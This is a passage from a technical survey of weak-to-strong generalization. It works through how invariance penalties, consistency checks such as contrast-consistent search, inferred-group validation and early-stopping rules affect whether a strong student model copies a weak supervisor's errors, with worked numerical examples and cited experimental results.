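| Agreement between two training runs | 100% | 100% | Tie |
| Same answer to rephrased questions | 100% | 100% if the supervisor is consistent | Tie |

Selecting for low entropy favours the simulator because its supervisor's errors are predictable. The density score is also higher for the simulator if the supervisor errs mostly in one direction, since the simulator's answers are then less evenly split. The simulator and the truthful student tie on agreement between runs only because the truthful student makes no errors. Two truthful students with 95% accuracy and independent errors would agree on 90.5% of the questions, so selecting for agreement would also favour the simulator.

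### Consistency and truth

The last line of the table is the most promising for a truthful student, because real supervisors are often inconsistent. The swap test for supervisors also works on students. A developer can also reword a student's questions or check whether its answers to different questions contradict each other. If a supervisor ranks reply A above B, B above C and C above A, at least one of those rankings is wrong, and a student that copies all three fails the contradiction check.

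Such checks plausibly favour the truth. A pretrained student has learned from text in which true statements support one another, so it can often infer one from others. A weak supervisor's mistakes may lack such connections, in which case the student would have to learn them as separate exceptions, and some would contradict its other answers. Consistent with this, Zhu and colleagues found that a well-pretrained model was at first more accurate on clean labels than on the weak labels it trained on.

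Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method from 2022, uses consistency to find a language model's knowledge without labels. It trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. For each question, the model reads one version ending in "Yes" and another ending in "No", and the probe gives each a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training lowers the loss

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

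The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to one, and the second rewards confidence. A developer could select among the students by computing the same formula from each one's answers.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove that the loss cannot distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, let h be 1 for questions that contain the letter z and 0 for the rest. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has zero loss, because its two probabilities always sum to one and one of them is always zero. A second theorem shows that if the loss treats yes and no symmetrically, any probe can be changed to give arbitrary answers without changing its loss. A supervisor's answers are also a yes-or-no feature, so a probe that confidently simulates them can have zero loss too.

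These theorems show that other solutions exist, but not that training finds them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what several unsupervised methods learned from language models. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film review prompts, the methods' accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance. Two of them learned to detect the added word instead, and CCS did too in many of its runs.

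In a more realistic test, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The methods predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may have detected whether her word matched the proposed answer rather than what she believed. In another test, example answers showed Alice always getting questions about companies wrong. Nearly half of the CCS probes then predicted her wrong answers on new company questions, while still doing well on other topics. The other unsupervised methods mostly remained accurate.

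Better consistency conditions might exclude some of these features. Checking consistency under negation alone cannot distinguish true from false, because a probe that gets every answer backwards is just as consistent as one that gets every answer right. Experimenters usually use gold labels to choose between the two, so the procedure is not quite unsupervised. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, by Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, uses the logic of "and" to make CCS fully unsupervised. This can break the symmetry because "A and B" is false when only one of the two statements is true.

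Farquhar and colleagues dispute both parts of another reply, that few features of a model behave like beliefs and that a developer could therefore list them and pick out the model's own. They argue that predicting internet text requires modelling what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and that each set of beliefs may be as consistent as the model's own. In a post about the paper, they give a probability above 95% that CCS will not directly help with alignment strategies, and 70% that consistency-based methods in general will not.

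Later results are mixed. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes internal coherence maximization, which searches for labels that are logically consistent and that a language model can predict from one another. On small training sets, fine-tuning on these labels worked as well as fine-tuning on gold labels. This is good evidence that truth can be the most coherent pattern a pretrained model finds in a dataset.

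But their own tests, which used simpler methods that needed less compute, show how easily a method can pick up a pattern other than the intended one. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to maths problems, one correct and one incorrect, and added a note that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The note lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points, while extra punctuation changed it by less than five and a change of tense by less than two. On political statements, nearly all methods followed political leaning more closely than factual accuracy, even when the prompt was about accuracy. Combining many probes helped in some cases but not reliably.

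The methods were also about as confident about political value judgements, which have no agreed correct answer, as about maths solutions. High confidence therefore did not show that a question had an agreed answer, which is further evidence against selecting by low entropy.

Whether consistency helps therefore depends on what kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. If the supervisor is a small model, gaps in its knowledge may produce errors that contradict one another, and a student that copies them can fail a consistency check. A general tendency, such as agreeing with the user, produces consistent errors, which pass the check. Canavan and colleagues warn that without gold labels, such a failure may go unnoticed until it causes serious harm.

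A developer can test for suspected tendencies without gold labels by adapting Farquhar and colleagues' experiment. If the developer adds a randomly chosen opinion, yes or no, to each yes-or-no question, a student that ignores the opinion will match it about half the time, whatever the true answers are. A student that matches it much more often is following the opinion. The test works only for tendencies the developer has thought of, and a student that passes may still copy other mistakes.

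## Choosing the penalty strength

Training with an invariance penalty gives the developer two more measurements of each candidate, neither of which requires gold labels. The pooled weak risk is the candidate's average loss on all the supervisors' labels. The invariance violation is the quantity that the penalty strength λ multiplies, such as the variance of the risks in V-REx. A larger λ usually reduces the violation but raises the weak risk, and several rules for selecting the best λ are based on this trade-off.

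### What a stronger penalty does

If training finds the exact minimum of the objective, raising λ can never lower the pooled risk R or increase the violation V. Let f be the best model at λ and g the best model at a larger value λ′. Each is at least as good as the other under its own objective:

R(f) + λV(f) ≤ R(g) + λV(g)

R(g) + λ′V(g) ≤ R(f) + λ′V(f)

Adding the two lines gives (λ′ − λ)(V(g) − V(f)) ≤ 0, so g's violation is no larger than f's. The first line then implies that g's risk is no lower than f's.

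In the earlier example, supervisors A and B are wrong on 10% and 20% of the questions. Suppose a student answers every question correctly, always with the same confidence p, and that V-REx training can change only p. With the logarithmic loss, the student's risks with A and B differ by 0.1 · ln(p / (1 − p)), so the student can reduce the variance of these risks by becoming less confident.

| λ | Confidence p | Average weak risk | Variance of the risks |
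|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 0.42 | 0.0075 |
| 10 | 81% | 0.43 | 0.0054 |
| 100 | 67% | 0.51 | 0.0013 |
| 1,000 | 53% | 0.65 | 0.00004 |
| Limit | 50% | 0.69 | 0 |

The student is 100% accurate in the first four rows, although its risk and variance change a lot. In the limit, it assigns a probability of one half to both answers to every question. Its risk is then ln 2 with every supervisor, so it satisfies the penalty perfectly but is useless. A developer who selected for the smallest violation could choose this constant predictor. Selecting for the lowest risk on the training labels would always favour λ = 0, and selecting for the lowest risk on held-out weak labels rewards imitating the supervisors.

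A more flexible student can also equalise its risks by copying some of the less accurate supervisor's mistakes. A and B share two mistakes, and B makes 18 that A does not. A student that copies both shared mistakes and five of the mistakes only B makes disagrees with each supervisor on 13 of the 100 questions, so the variance is zero. No student can have fewer than 26 mismatches in total, because A and B disagree with each other on 26 questions. If the risk is the share of mismatches, no student does better than this one under V-REx at any λ, or under group DRO, but it is only 93% accurate. A student that copies only the two shared mistakes also has 26 mismatches but is 98% accurate, so the penalty lowers accuracy by five points.

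### Weighted validation scores

*A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization* (2023) analyses a similar trade-off between classification risk and the discrepancy between domains. Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues define T(Δ) as the smallest discrepancy between the seen and unseen domains that a representation can achieve while its risk on the seen domains is at most Δ. They prove that T never increases with Δ, because a looser limit only adds representations to choose from. If the measure of discrepancy is convex, T is convex too, so allowing more risk brings diminishing reductions in discrepancy.

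They conclude that no model can minimise both quantities at once. This claim is stronger than the theorem, since a function that never increases can also be flat.

Based on this result, they select the candidate with the lowest value of

(1 − α) · classification risk + α · domain discrepancy

on held-out data from the seen domains. They set α to 0.2 by hand because they considered classification more important, and found that values between 0.1 and 0.3 worked about as well. To avoid extreme candidates, they also kept only checkpoints between the 5th and 50th percentiles of validation loss for each setting.

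Lyu and colleagues compared this score with source validation for twelve algorithms in DomainBed. Selecting by the score gave a better model for seven of them on PACS, a set of pictures in four visual styles, for eight on VLCS, and for nine on the reversed domain of Colored MNIST. Average accuracy across the twelve fell by 0.4 points on PACS and rose by 0.5 points on VLCS and 1.3 points on Colored MNIST. The largest gain on Colored MNIST was for V-REx, from 10.2% to 15.6%, still far below the 75% that a model using shape can reach. They leave the automatic choice of α as an open problem.

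Their score would need a different measure of discrepancy in weak-to-strong training. They use maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the distributions of a network's learned features across domains. When all supervisors label the same inputs, each candidate's feature distributions are identical across domains, so the discrepancy is always zero and the score reduces to the weak risk.

Using the variance of the risks instead does not help against shared errors. The table uses the earlier example of three supervisors who are each 80% accurate and share 10 mistakes on 100 questions, again with the fraction of mismatches as the risk.

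| Candidate | Pooled weak risk | Variance of the risks | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator of supervisor 1 | 13.3% | 0.0089 | 80% |
| Copier of shared errors | 10% | 0 | 90% |
| Truthful student | 20% | 0 | 100% |
| Random guesser | 50% | 0 | 50% |

The copier has the lowest risk and ties for the lowest variance, so there is no trade-off between the two here. It therefore has the best weighted score at every α below 1, and at α = 1 it ties with the truthful student and the guesser.

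### Risk budgets and the discrepancy principle

A developer can instead set a budget, the highest weak risk they will accept, and choose the largest λ that stays within it. This rule can select a truthful student over one that agrees more closely with the supervisors. Suppose that increasing λ produces first the copier, then the truthful student, and then the guesser. The rule selects the copier with a budget of 15%, the truthful student with any budget from 20% to just under 50%, and the guesser with a larger budget.

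Exact minimisation of V-REx would never produce the truthful student, because the copier has the lower objective at every λ. In practice, a strong penalty might still produce one if it slows the student's learning of the shared errors. The budget rule depends on an effect like this to produce a truthful candidate.

Regularization theory offers a way to set the budget. It deals with problems such as reconstructing a sharp image from a blurred and noisy one, where a solution that fits the measurements too closely reproduces their noise. The discrepancy principle, usually credited to the mathematician Vladimir Morozov, is to stop improving the fit once the remaining misfit equals the known noise level. Even the true solution would not fit the measurements better than that. Applied here, the developer picks the largest λ that satisfies

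pooled weak risk ≤ τ · η

where η is the supervisors' average error rate and τ is a safety factor of 1 or slightly more.

Choosing λ with a budget for label mismatches would work well on Colored MNIST, where a random quarter of the labels are wrong. The colour model mismatches 15% of the pooled training labels and the shape model 25%. A developer who knows the noise level can see that 15% is too low for a model that only recognises digits. If a larger λ produces the shape model, a budget of 25% selects it.

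In the example with three supervisors, setting the budget to the true error rate of 20% likewise selects the truthful student. Without gold labels, however, the developer has to estimate that rate from the supervisors' agreement, and the label model's estimate was only 11%. With a budget of 11%, the truthful student fails and the copier passes, for a selection regret of 10 points. The estimate leaves out the supervisors' shared errors, so students that copy them are more likely to pass.

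Even the correct error rate does not guarantee a truthful student. A student could copy the 10 shared mistakes and also miss 10 questions that all three supervisors answer correctly. Its answers would differ from each supervisor's on 20 questions, just as the truthful student's do, but its accuracy would be only 80%.

The budget can also be too strict for a student that is truthful but imperfect. If such a student is 95% accurate and its errors are independent of the supervisors' errors, its answers differ from 23% of their labels, so τ must be at least 1.15. The right τ therefore depends on the student's accuracy, which the developer does not know.

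### Validation on inferred groups

Worst-group accuracy usually requires group labels, but some methods infer the groups instead.

Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, use a deliberately biased classifier for this. They usually first train an image network without labels, by a method that teaches it to recognise altered versions of the same picture. They then freeze the network and train a simple linear classifier on its features to predict the class labels. This classifier tends to rely on shortcuts such as the background, so its predictions can stand in for the missing group labels. The validation score averages a candidate's accuracy over all combinations of class label y and biased prediction b:

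balanced accuracy = (1/K²) · Σ_y Σ_b accuracy on S(y, b)

Here K is the number of classes, and S(y, b) contains the validation examples with label y and biased prediction b. For tasks with few classes, they found the lowest of these accuracies more suitable than the average.

On Colored MNIST, suppose the biased classifier predicts from colour. A candidate that does the same is right on every example whose colour agrees with its label and wrong on all the others, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. A candidate that predicts from shape scores 75% in all four groups. Selection by balanced accuracy therefore favours the shape model, unlike source validation.

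Tsirigotis and colleagues used the score to tune their training method, which corrects for the link between labels and biased predictions. The strength of this correction is much like λ, since setting it to zero gives ordinary training. Without group labels, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on the celebrity photographs, compared with 72.6% and 47.2% for ordinary training. A similar method tuned with group labels reached 90.5% and 88.1%.

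The score works only if the biased classifier keeps making mistakes on the rare cases. If it learns to predict every label correctly, its predictions no longer separate rare cases from common ones, and balanced accuracy becomes ordinary accuracy. On a set of corrupted images, the score's correlation with test accuracy was 0.82 when the biased classifier used features learned without labels, but 0.69 when the entire classifier was trained on the labels.

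Clustering is another way to infer groups. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (Roburin, Corbière and colleagues, 2022) clusters images by statistics that capture textures and colours, then divides each cluster by class label. It trains with group DRO on these pseudo-groups and chooses settings by the worst pseudo-group's validation accuracy. Accuracy on the worst true group was 85.3% for Waterbirds and 80.3% for the celebrity photographs. With settings that earlier work had tuned on true group labels, it was 85.3% and 77.9%, so choosing settings on pseudo-groups did not lower accuracy on either dataset.

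Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, instead balance the validation set by matching examples. They train a network to recognise which domain an image comes from, given its class label, so that it learns the features whose link to the label varies between domains. They then pair each validation example with the example from a different class that is most similar in these features. For example, a picture of a cow would be paired with a picture of a camel on similar ground. With the same matching also used during training, the method reached 69.7% accuracy on the reversed domain of Colored MNIST.

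With supervisors as environments, the network would have to predict which supervisor gave a label. It could learn only from inputs where the supervisors disagree, because a label they all give carries no information about its source. The matching would therefore miss errors that all the supervisors share.

### Rare cases and wrong labels

All three validation methods assume correct class labels. With weak labels, the examples that contradict a shortcut include both genuine rare cases and mislabelled common ones, and the mislabelled ones can easily be the majority.

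Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer to 950 of 1,000 validation questions (the common cases) and the wrong answer to the other 50 (the rare cases), and a supervisor mislabels 20% of each group. The labels then differ from the shortcut's answers on 190 mislabelled common cases and 40 correctly labelled rare ones. In this apparent minority group of 230, 83% of the labels are wrong. The table compares three students, assuming the same proportions in both classes.

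| Student | True accuracy | Ordinary weak accuracy | Accuracy on the apparent minority | Balanced weak accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 100% | 80% | 17% | 58% |
| Follows the shortcut | 95% | 77% | 0% | 50% |
| Supervisor simulator | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the supervisor's errors are random, balancing can help by increasing the truthful student's lead over the shortcut student from 3 to 8 points. If a student can predict the errors, balancing increases the simulator's lead over the truthful student from 20 to 42 points, and selecting by the worst group would increase it to 83.

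Training methods that give more weight to high-loss examples have the same weakness. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) tested several on training data with random label errors. In a synthetic task, JTT mainly gave extra weight to the mislabelled examples and memorised them. The paper's own method chooses the weights with a second network that can represent only simple patterns, so it cannot easily single out randomly mislabelled examples. This method did much better than JTT on Waterbirds and the celebrity photographs when some training labels were wrong.

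But a weak supervisor's errors may also follow a simple pattern, such as labeling every review that contains the word "beautiful" as positive. The second network could then find those errors just as it finds a genuine minority. The method also works better when group labels are available for tuning. One version reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.9% on Waterbirds and 79.9% on the celebrity photographs with a tenth of the group labels, but only 69.3% and 52.4% when tuned for average accuracy alone.

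### Fixed defaults and averaging

A developer can also fix λ in advance, for example at a benchmark's default or at a value tuned on other tasks. This prevents the selection step from favouring the supervisors' errors, but the same λ can have different effects on different tasks. If every loss doubles, the sum of the risks in V-REx doubles and their variance quadruples, so the penalty becomes twice as strong relative to the risk. Doubling the number of similar supervisors roughly halves the penalty's relative strength, because the sum doubles while the variance stays about the same. Using the average risk instead of the sum removes this dependence on the number of supervisors.

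Group DRO has no λ, but the effect of its group step size also depends on the task. Suppose a student stays truthful and disagrees with 10% of supervisor A's labels and 20% of supervisor B's, and its loss is the fraction of labels it disagrees with. With a step size of 0.01 and equal starting weights, B's weight rises to 73% after 1,000 updates for each supervisor and to over 99% after 5,000. In a long run, training would therefore rely almost entirely on the less accurate supervisor's labels, at least until the student began to copy them.

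The developer can also train candidates with a range of λ values and combine their predictions. This avoids relying on a single λ, but the range still matters, because imitators will outnumber the other candidates if most of the values are too small.

How the developer combines the predictions also matters, because a stronger penalty can lower a student's confidence. Suppose a weakly penalised candidate gives the correct answer a probability of only 5%, while two strongly penalised ones give it 67% and 53%, as in the first table. The average is 42%, so averaging gives the wrong answer, while a majority vote gives the correct one. Voting keeps confident imitators from having too much influence, but it counts a nearly constant predictor as much as a good student.

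### An experiment with several weak supervisors

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained students to match a weighted average of the predictions of several weak models, called supervisors. Their method, RAVEN, uses weights that sum to one and has no invariance penalty. It first trains the student on examples where all supervisors agree, keeping the weights equal. It then trains on all the examples, adjusting both the student and the weights to lower the same loss.

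RAVEN's weighting is therefore the opposite of group DRO's. If the student is truthful and supervisor A is more accurate than supervisor B, RAVEN would give more weight to A, and group DRO would give more weight to B.

RAVEN averaged 52.0% accuracy with three supervisors on wildlife photographs, tissue slides and satellite images that differed from the supervisors' training data. Equal weights averaged 49.7%, and a single supervisor averaged 46.8%. Training only on the best supervisor's labels gave 51.7%, but finding that supervisor would require gold labels. RAVEN usually gave the most accurate supervisor the highest weight without using gold labels.

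Their explanation for this assumes that the supervisors' combined predictions resemble those of the best supervisor. Shared errors can make that assumption false. If two supervisors make many of the same mistakes and a third errs independently, the combined predictions may be closest to one of the first two even if the third is more accurate.

To tune RAVEN on the image tasks, Jeon and colleagues searched over 192 combinations of four learning rates for the student, four for the weights, three lengths of the initial phase and four run lengths. They chose the combination with the lowest loss on a held-out tenth of the data, but do not say whether the labels in that tenth were gold or weak.

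If λ was chosen using gold labels, the choice relied on information that real weak-to-strong training lacks. If it was chosen using weak labels and the loss used the learned weights, a candidate could lower the loss by moving weight to a supervisor it already imitated. Jeon and colleagues describe a similar shortcut during training, which is why they keep the weights equal at first. Their results support learning which supervisors to trust but do not provide a way to choose λ without gold labels.

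## Choosing when to stop

A student that copies its supervisors by the end of training may have been more truthful earlier in the run, so stopping at the right checkpoint could avoid many of the supervisors' mistakes. Held-out weak labels are a poor way to choose that checkpoint because a student can score well on them by copying its supervisors. A developer without gold labels therefore needs either another signal for when to stop or a training method that makes the stopping time matter less.

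### Drifting within one pass

A student usually needs several passes through the data to memorise individual training examples, but it can start to reproduce its supervisor's mistakes in a single pass, by learning the pattern behind them. It may still learn to answer correctly first, because a pretrained model often already represents the distinction that a task depends on and may need only a few labels to start using it. The supervisor's mistakes tend to follow a less familiar pattern, which takes more labels to learn.

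A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose the supervisor's output is the truth, a component of size 1, plus an error of size 0.5. The student learns the truth at rate 1 and the error at rate 0.05, so after time t it has picked up a share 1 − e^(−t) of the first and 1 − e^(−0.05t) of the second. Its squared distances are then

from the supervisor: e^(−2t) + 0.25 · e^(−0.1t)

from the truth: e^(−2t) + 0.25 · (1 − e^(−0.05t))²

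| Training time t | Distance from the supervisor | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 0.002 | 0.21 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.25 |

The student is closest to the truth at about t = 3.2, but it ends up with exactly the same amount of error as its supervisor. The calculation does not depend on a finite training set, so memorisation plays no part. The student's distance from the supervisor falls throughout, so it does not indicate when to stop.

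### Measurements on language models

In 2023, Burns and colleagues tracked accuracy on gold labels as student models from the GPT-4 family trained on labels from a supervisor model. When the student had used far more pretraining compute than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the training data. When the gap in compute was small, accuracy typically rose until the end.

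On language tasks, stopping at the best gold-label accuracy gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end and 10 points higher than stopping on weak labels. Stopping on weak labels therefore achieved only about a third of the possible gain. On reward modelling, gold-label stopping added about 5 points over training to the end. Like other oracle results, these figures may be slightly too high.

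The students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied or shared some mistakes. Larger students repeated fewer of these mistakes than smaller ones, even without early stopping. They probably lost more from the drift because they had more accuracy to lose.

Burns and colleagues reduced the drift with a confidence loss, which mixes the student's own current answer into the training label:

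training label = (1 − α) · supervisor's probability + α · student's answer, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.9. With α = 0.5, the training label is 0.65, so training no longer pushes the student to change its answer to "no". When the gap between student and supervisor was large, gold-label stopping beat weak-label stopping by 15 points of PGR with ordinary training, but by only about 5 with the confidence loss. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss also raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. But it slightly hurt smaller students, and it protects a student's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

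EleutherAI later repeated the language experiments with Llama 3 8B as the student and a Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters as the supervisor. It trained for up to three passes and always chose the stopping point on weak labels. The students beat their supervisors on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement, but no change to the training helped consistently. The changes included the following:

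- retraining a fresh student on the first student's answers
- three modified losses
- dropping or relabelling examples where a simple classifier on the student's activations disagreed with the supervisor

The confidence loss came closest, beating the ordinary loss on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135).

EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly all of the student's knowledge of these tasks. However, its experiments are a weak test of stopping because it did not compare stopping based on weak labels with stopping based on gold labels. The gap between the two models was also modest, and Burns and colleagues found little benefit from the confidence loss at similar gaps.

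Removing doubtful labels before training is another way to limit the drift. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, had a weak model answer each maths question ten times and kept the questions on which its answers were most consistent. On grade-school problems, this raised a Llama 3 70B student's accuracy from 75.2% to 80.3% and its PGR from 7% to 99%, though the whole gap was less than six points. Too strict a threshold removed the harder questions and lowered accuracy, so the developer still has to choose the threshold. The filter also keeps wrong answers that the weak model gives consistently.

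### When a student can train to the end

In some theoretical models, the student must stop training early to beat its supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, by Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, studies two-layer networks with a fixed, random bottom layer and a trained top layer. The student has many more neurons than the supervisor and trains on unlimited data labelled by it. If the student trains long enough, it reproduces the supervisor exactly, as in the calculation above.

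With a finite dataset, the result depends on the amount of data. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a student that learns its own features. The artificial examples contain easy patterns, hard patterns or both, plus irrelevant noise. The supervisor can learn only the easy patterns, so it guesses on examples that contain only hard ones. It still labels the mixed examples correctly, and the student can learn the hard patterns from those.

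They prove that, with plenty of data, there is an early point at which the student gives the true answer to every training example, including the mislabelled ones, and makes almost no errors on new examples. Accuracy later declined in their experiments, but they did not prove that it must. They attribute the decline to the mislabelled examples, which keep a strong influence on training while the examples the student already fits have little.

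Suppose 45 examples with a hard pattern have correct labels and 15 have wrong ones. With the logarithmic loss, an example's pull on the student's output is one minus the probability the student gives that example's label. At the start, when the student gives every answer a probability of 50%, the correct labels together pull three times as hard as the wrong ones (22.5 against 7.5). Once the student gives the true answers a probability of 90%, the wrong labels together pull three times as hard as the correct ones (13.5 against 4.5). If the student treated all 60 examples alike, the wrong labels would only lower its confidence in the true answers to 75%. Its accuracy falls if it can recognize the examples on which the supervisor guessed, for instance because they contain no easy pattern.

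Oh and colleagues trained student models on labels from a supervisor that was 85.1% accurate. With 75 training examples, the student fitted all the weak labels but did no better than its supervisor on new examples. With 2,000, it beat the supervisor when trained to the end. With 20,000, it was nearly perfect early in training and then got worse. With less data, the student fits the labels largely by memorising noise, which keeps the influence of different examples more even, so the correct labels can still outweigh the wrong ones.

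Wu and Sahai find conditions under which a student that fits all its weak labels generalises well, in a simplified linear model. Early stopping is therefore not always necessary, but a developer without gold labels may not know which case applies. Collecting more weak labels can make stopping more important. When Oh and colleagues trained every student for 300 passes on altered images of handwritten digits, the average gain over the supervisor was 2.4 points with 1,000 examples but 0.7 with 2,500, although the results varied by one to three points between runs.

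### What the best stopping time depends on

In the calculation above, the best time to stop depends on how fast the student learns the error. If it learns the error at rate 0.5 instead of 0.05, the best time falls from 3.2 to about 1.75, and the smallest distance from the truth rises from 0.007 to 0.115.

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, give a formula for networks of the kind that Medvedev and colleagues studied. For a target with a single level of complexity, a good stopping time is

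T = [ln m + ln(1/E)] / σ²

Here m is the supervisor's number of neurons, E is its squared error as a fraction of the target's size, and σ² is the rate at which the student learns patterns as complex as the target. Only m is easy to find. The error matters surprisingly little. With m = 1,000, halving E from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the numerator only from 9.2 to 9.9. The complexity of the target matters much more. In this model, raising the target's degree from 2 to 4 (roughly, giving the pattern finer detail) multiplies the learning time by a factor that grows with the square of the number of input dimensions.

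If the supervisor can represent the whole target, the developer does not need to find the exact time to stop training. The student will outperform the supervisor by a wide margin if training stops at any point after the student has learned the most complex part of the target and before it learns patterns at the limit of the supervisor's capacity. This window is longer when the supervisor is more capable.

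A target that mixes simple and complex parts can still force a compromise. In one example, by the time the student has learned a small complex part, it has also copied errors on the large simple part. If the supervisor's error is E, the student's lowest error is proportional to E^(5/3), compared with E² for either part alone. Ignoring constant factors, a supervisor error of 0.001 leads to a student error of about 0.00001 instead of 0.000001.

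In this theory, if the supervisor's error is E, the student's error is at least E² for any target and any stopping time, so a supervisor error of 0.1 means a student error of at least 0.01. Medvedev and colleagues prove a similar limit for a broader class of models, and conclude that a student cannot become accurate when its supervisor is only slightly better than chance. If part of the target is beyond the supervisor's capacity, early stopping may improve on the supervisor's error by only a constant factor.

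Early stopping mainly suppresses errors that come from the supervisor's particular random neurons. These errors differ between supervisors of the same size, so averaging many such supervisors would also remove them, but it would not restore what no supervisor of that size can represent. These results describe an infinitely wide student that starts from zero, and they rely on an approximation that Oliveira and Paquette checked in simulations but did not prove. A pretrained student may already represent what its supervisors cannot, so it may gain more from stopping early.

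### Label Wave

Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, propose a rule called Label Wave that needs no validation labels. It watches how often the network changes its mind about the training examples:

1. After each pass, count the training examples whose predicted label differs from the one after the previous pass.
2. Average this count over the last k passes to smooth out chance variation.
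3. Save the network whenever the average reaches a new low.
4. Stop when the average has failed to reach a new low a set number of times in a row, and return the last saved network.

Suppose the counts after passes 2 to 8 are 900, 500, 300, 220, 260, 340 and 400. With k = 2, the averages from pass 3 onwards are 700, 400, 260, 240, 300 and 370. A developer who allows two failures stops after pass 8 and keeps the network from pass 6.

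The rule works if predictions settle while the network learns simple patterns and become unstable when it starts to fit wrong labels. Yuan and colleagues observed this in image classifiers. Fitting the wrong labels also disturbed predictions on correctly labelled examples, more than half of which no longer had stable correct predictions. On a standard image dataset with 40% random label errors, Label Wave reached 79.5% accuracy, compared with 80.0% for the best checkpoint. With a similar share of real human errors, the figures were 76.0% and 76.2%. In nearly all their tests, Label Wave's accuracy was on average less than one percentage point below that of the best checkpoint.

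Label Wave also beat validation with held-out noisy labels, partly because it leaves all the data for training. It may fail to find a stopping point when few labels are wrong or when strong regularisation prevents the unstable phase. Yuan and colleagues argue that early stopping may be unnecessary in those cases.

That argument is less reassuring when a weak supervisor provides the labels. A student could learn the supervisor's predictable mistakes without becoming unstable. If it copies 100 mistakes on 1,000 questions evenly over ten intervals, only ten extra predictions change per interval, and ordinary fluctuations could easily hide them. Yuan and colleagues tested artificial and human errors, mostly in images, but not labels from a weaker model. A developer who trains for a single pass over the data would also have to compare predictions every few hundred steps, and could use a fixed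 set of unlabelled inputs to do so.

A developer with a rough estimate of the supervisor's error can also apply the discrepancy principle, as when choosing a penalty strength, and stop once the student's distance from the weak labels falls to that estimate. In the first calculation, the supervisor's distance from the truth is 0.25. The student comes within 0.25 of the supervisor at about t = 1.6, when its own distance from the truth is 0.04. This is worse than the best possible 0.007 but much better than the supervisor's 0.25. An estimate half as large delays the stop to about t = 6.9 and gives a distance of 0.02, so a large mistake in the estimate does little harm here. It would do more harm if the student learned the supervisor's errors faster than the truth.

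### Checkpoint selection on shifted data

Domain generalization research has produced rules for choosing among the checkpoints of a finished run. Liu and colleagues' 2026 study of reliability-aware selection covers 540 runs with 51 checkpoints each, using five methods, including invariant risk minimization, V-REx and group DRO. Their rule first keeps the checkpoints whose accuracy on source validation data is within half a percentage point of the best. It then scores these on logarithmic loss and on calibration, which measures how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. Finally, it rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1 and picks the checkpoint whose worse score is lowest.

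On the 360 runs not used to develop it, the rule gave better probabilities on the target than selection by source accuracy. Target accuracy rose by 0.2 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.50. Across all 540 runs, 14% lost at least one point. The accuracy filter is essential because a network that is equally unsure about everything can be well calibrated. On one dataset, selection by calibration alone chose the untrained network in about 95% of runs, with a target accuracy of around 2%.

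With weak labels, the same filter could remove a truthful checkpoint before the rule uses its probabilities, because a later checkpoint that imitates the labeler would match more of the labels.

Averaging the parameters of several checkpoints avoids relying on a single one. In a separate comparison on one dataset, averaging reached 62.6%, against 61.0% for the reliability rule. But the method averages checkpoints from a stretch of training with low validation loss, and if that loss is computed from weak labels, most of those checkpoints may have already drifted.

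The choice of checkpoint can also determine whether a training method seems to work. For the best combinations in Napoli and Borin's activity-recognition benchmark, source validation recovered 53% of the oracle's gain on new datasets and 26% on new phone positions. One type of network scored 1.0 point below ordinary training on new datasets with checkpoints chosen by source validation, but 2.8 points above it with checkpoints chosen by the oracle.

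### When the penalty starts

The best stopping time also depends on when the IRMv1 or V-REx penalty starts. Starting it late avoids the constant answers that an early penalty can cause, but by then the student may already have learned the supervisors' mistakes, which the penalty then has to undo.

Defaults from other tasks can switch the penalty on at a bad time. With 20,000 weak labels and 32 examples per step, one pass through the data takes 625 steps. DomainBed's default of switching the penalty on at step 500 would leave only 125 steps of that pass with the penalty. If the student is most accurate at step 300, a developer who stops there gets a model trained without the penalty, whatever strength was chosen for it.

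The switch-on step also changes the set of candidates. Suppose a developer tries five penalty strengths, saves a checkpoint every 500 steps for a total of twenty per run, and switches the penalty on after step 5,000. If the runs share the same random seed, the first ten checkpoints are identical for all five strengths, so there are 60 different candidates instead of 100. A rule that compares candidates with their majority vote should count each set of identical checkpoints once, or it will give too much weight to training without the penalty.

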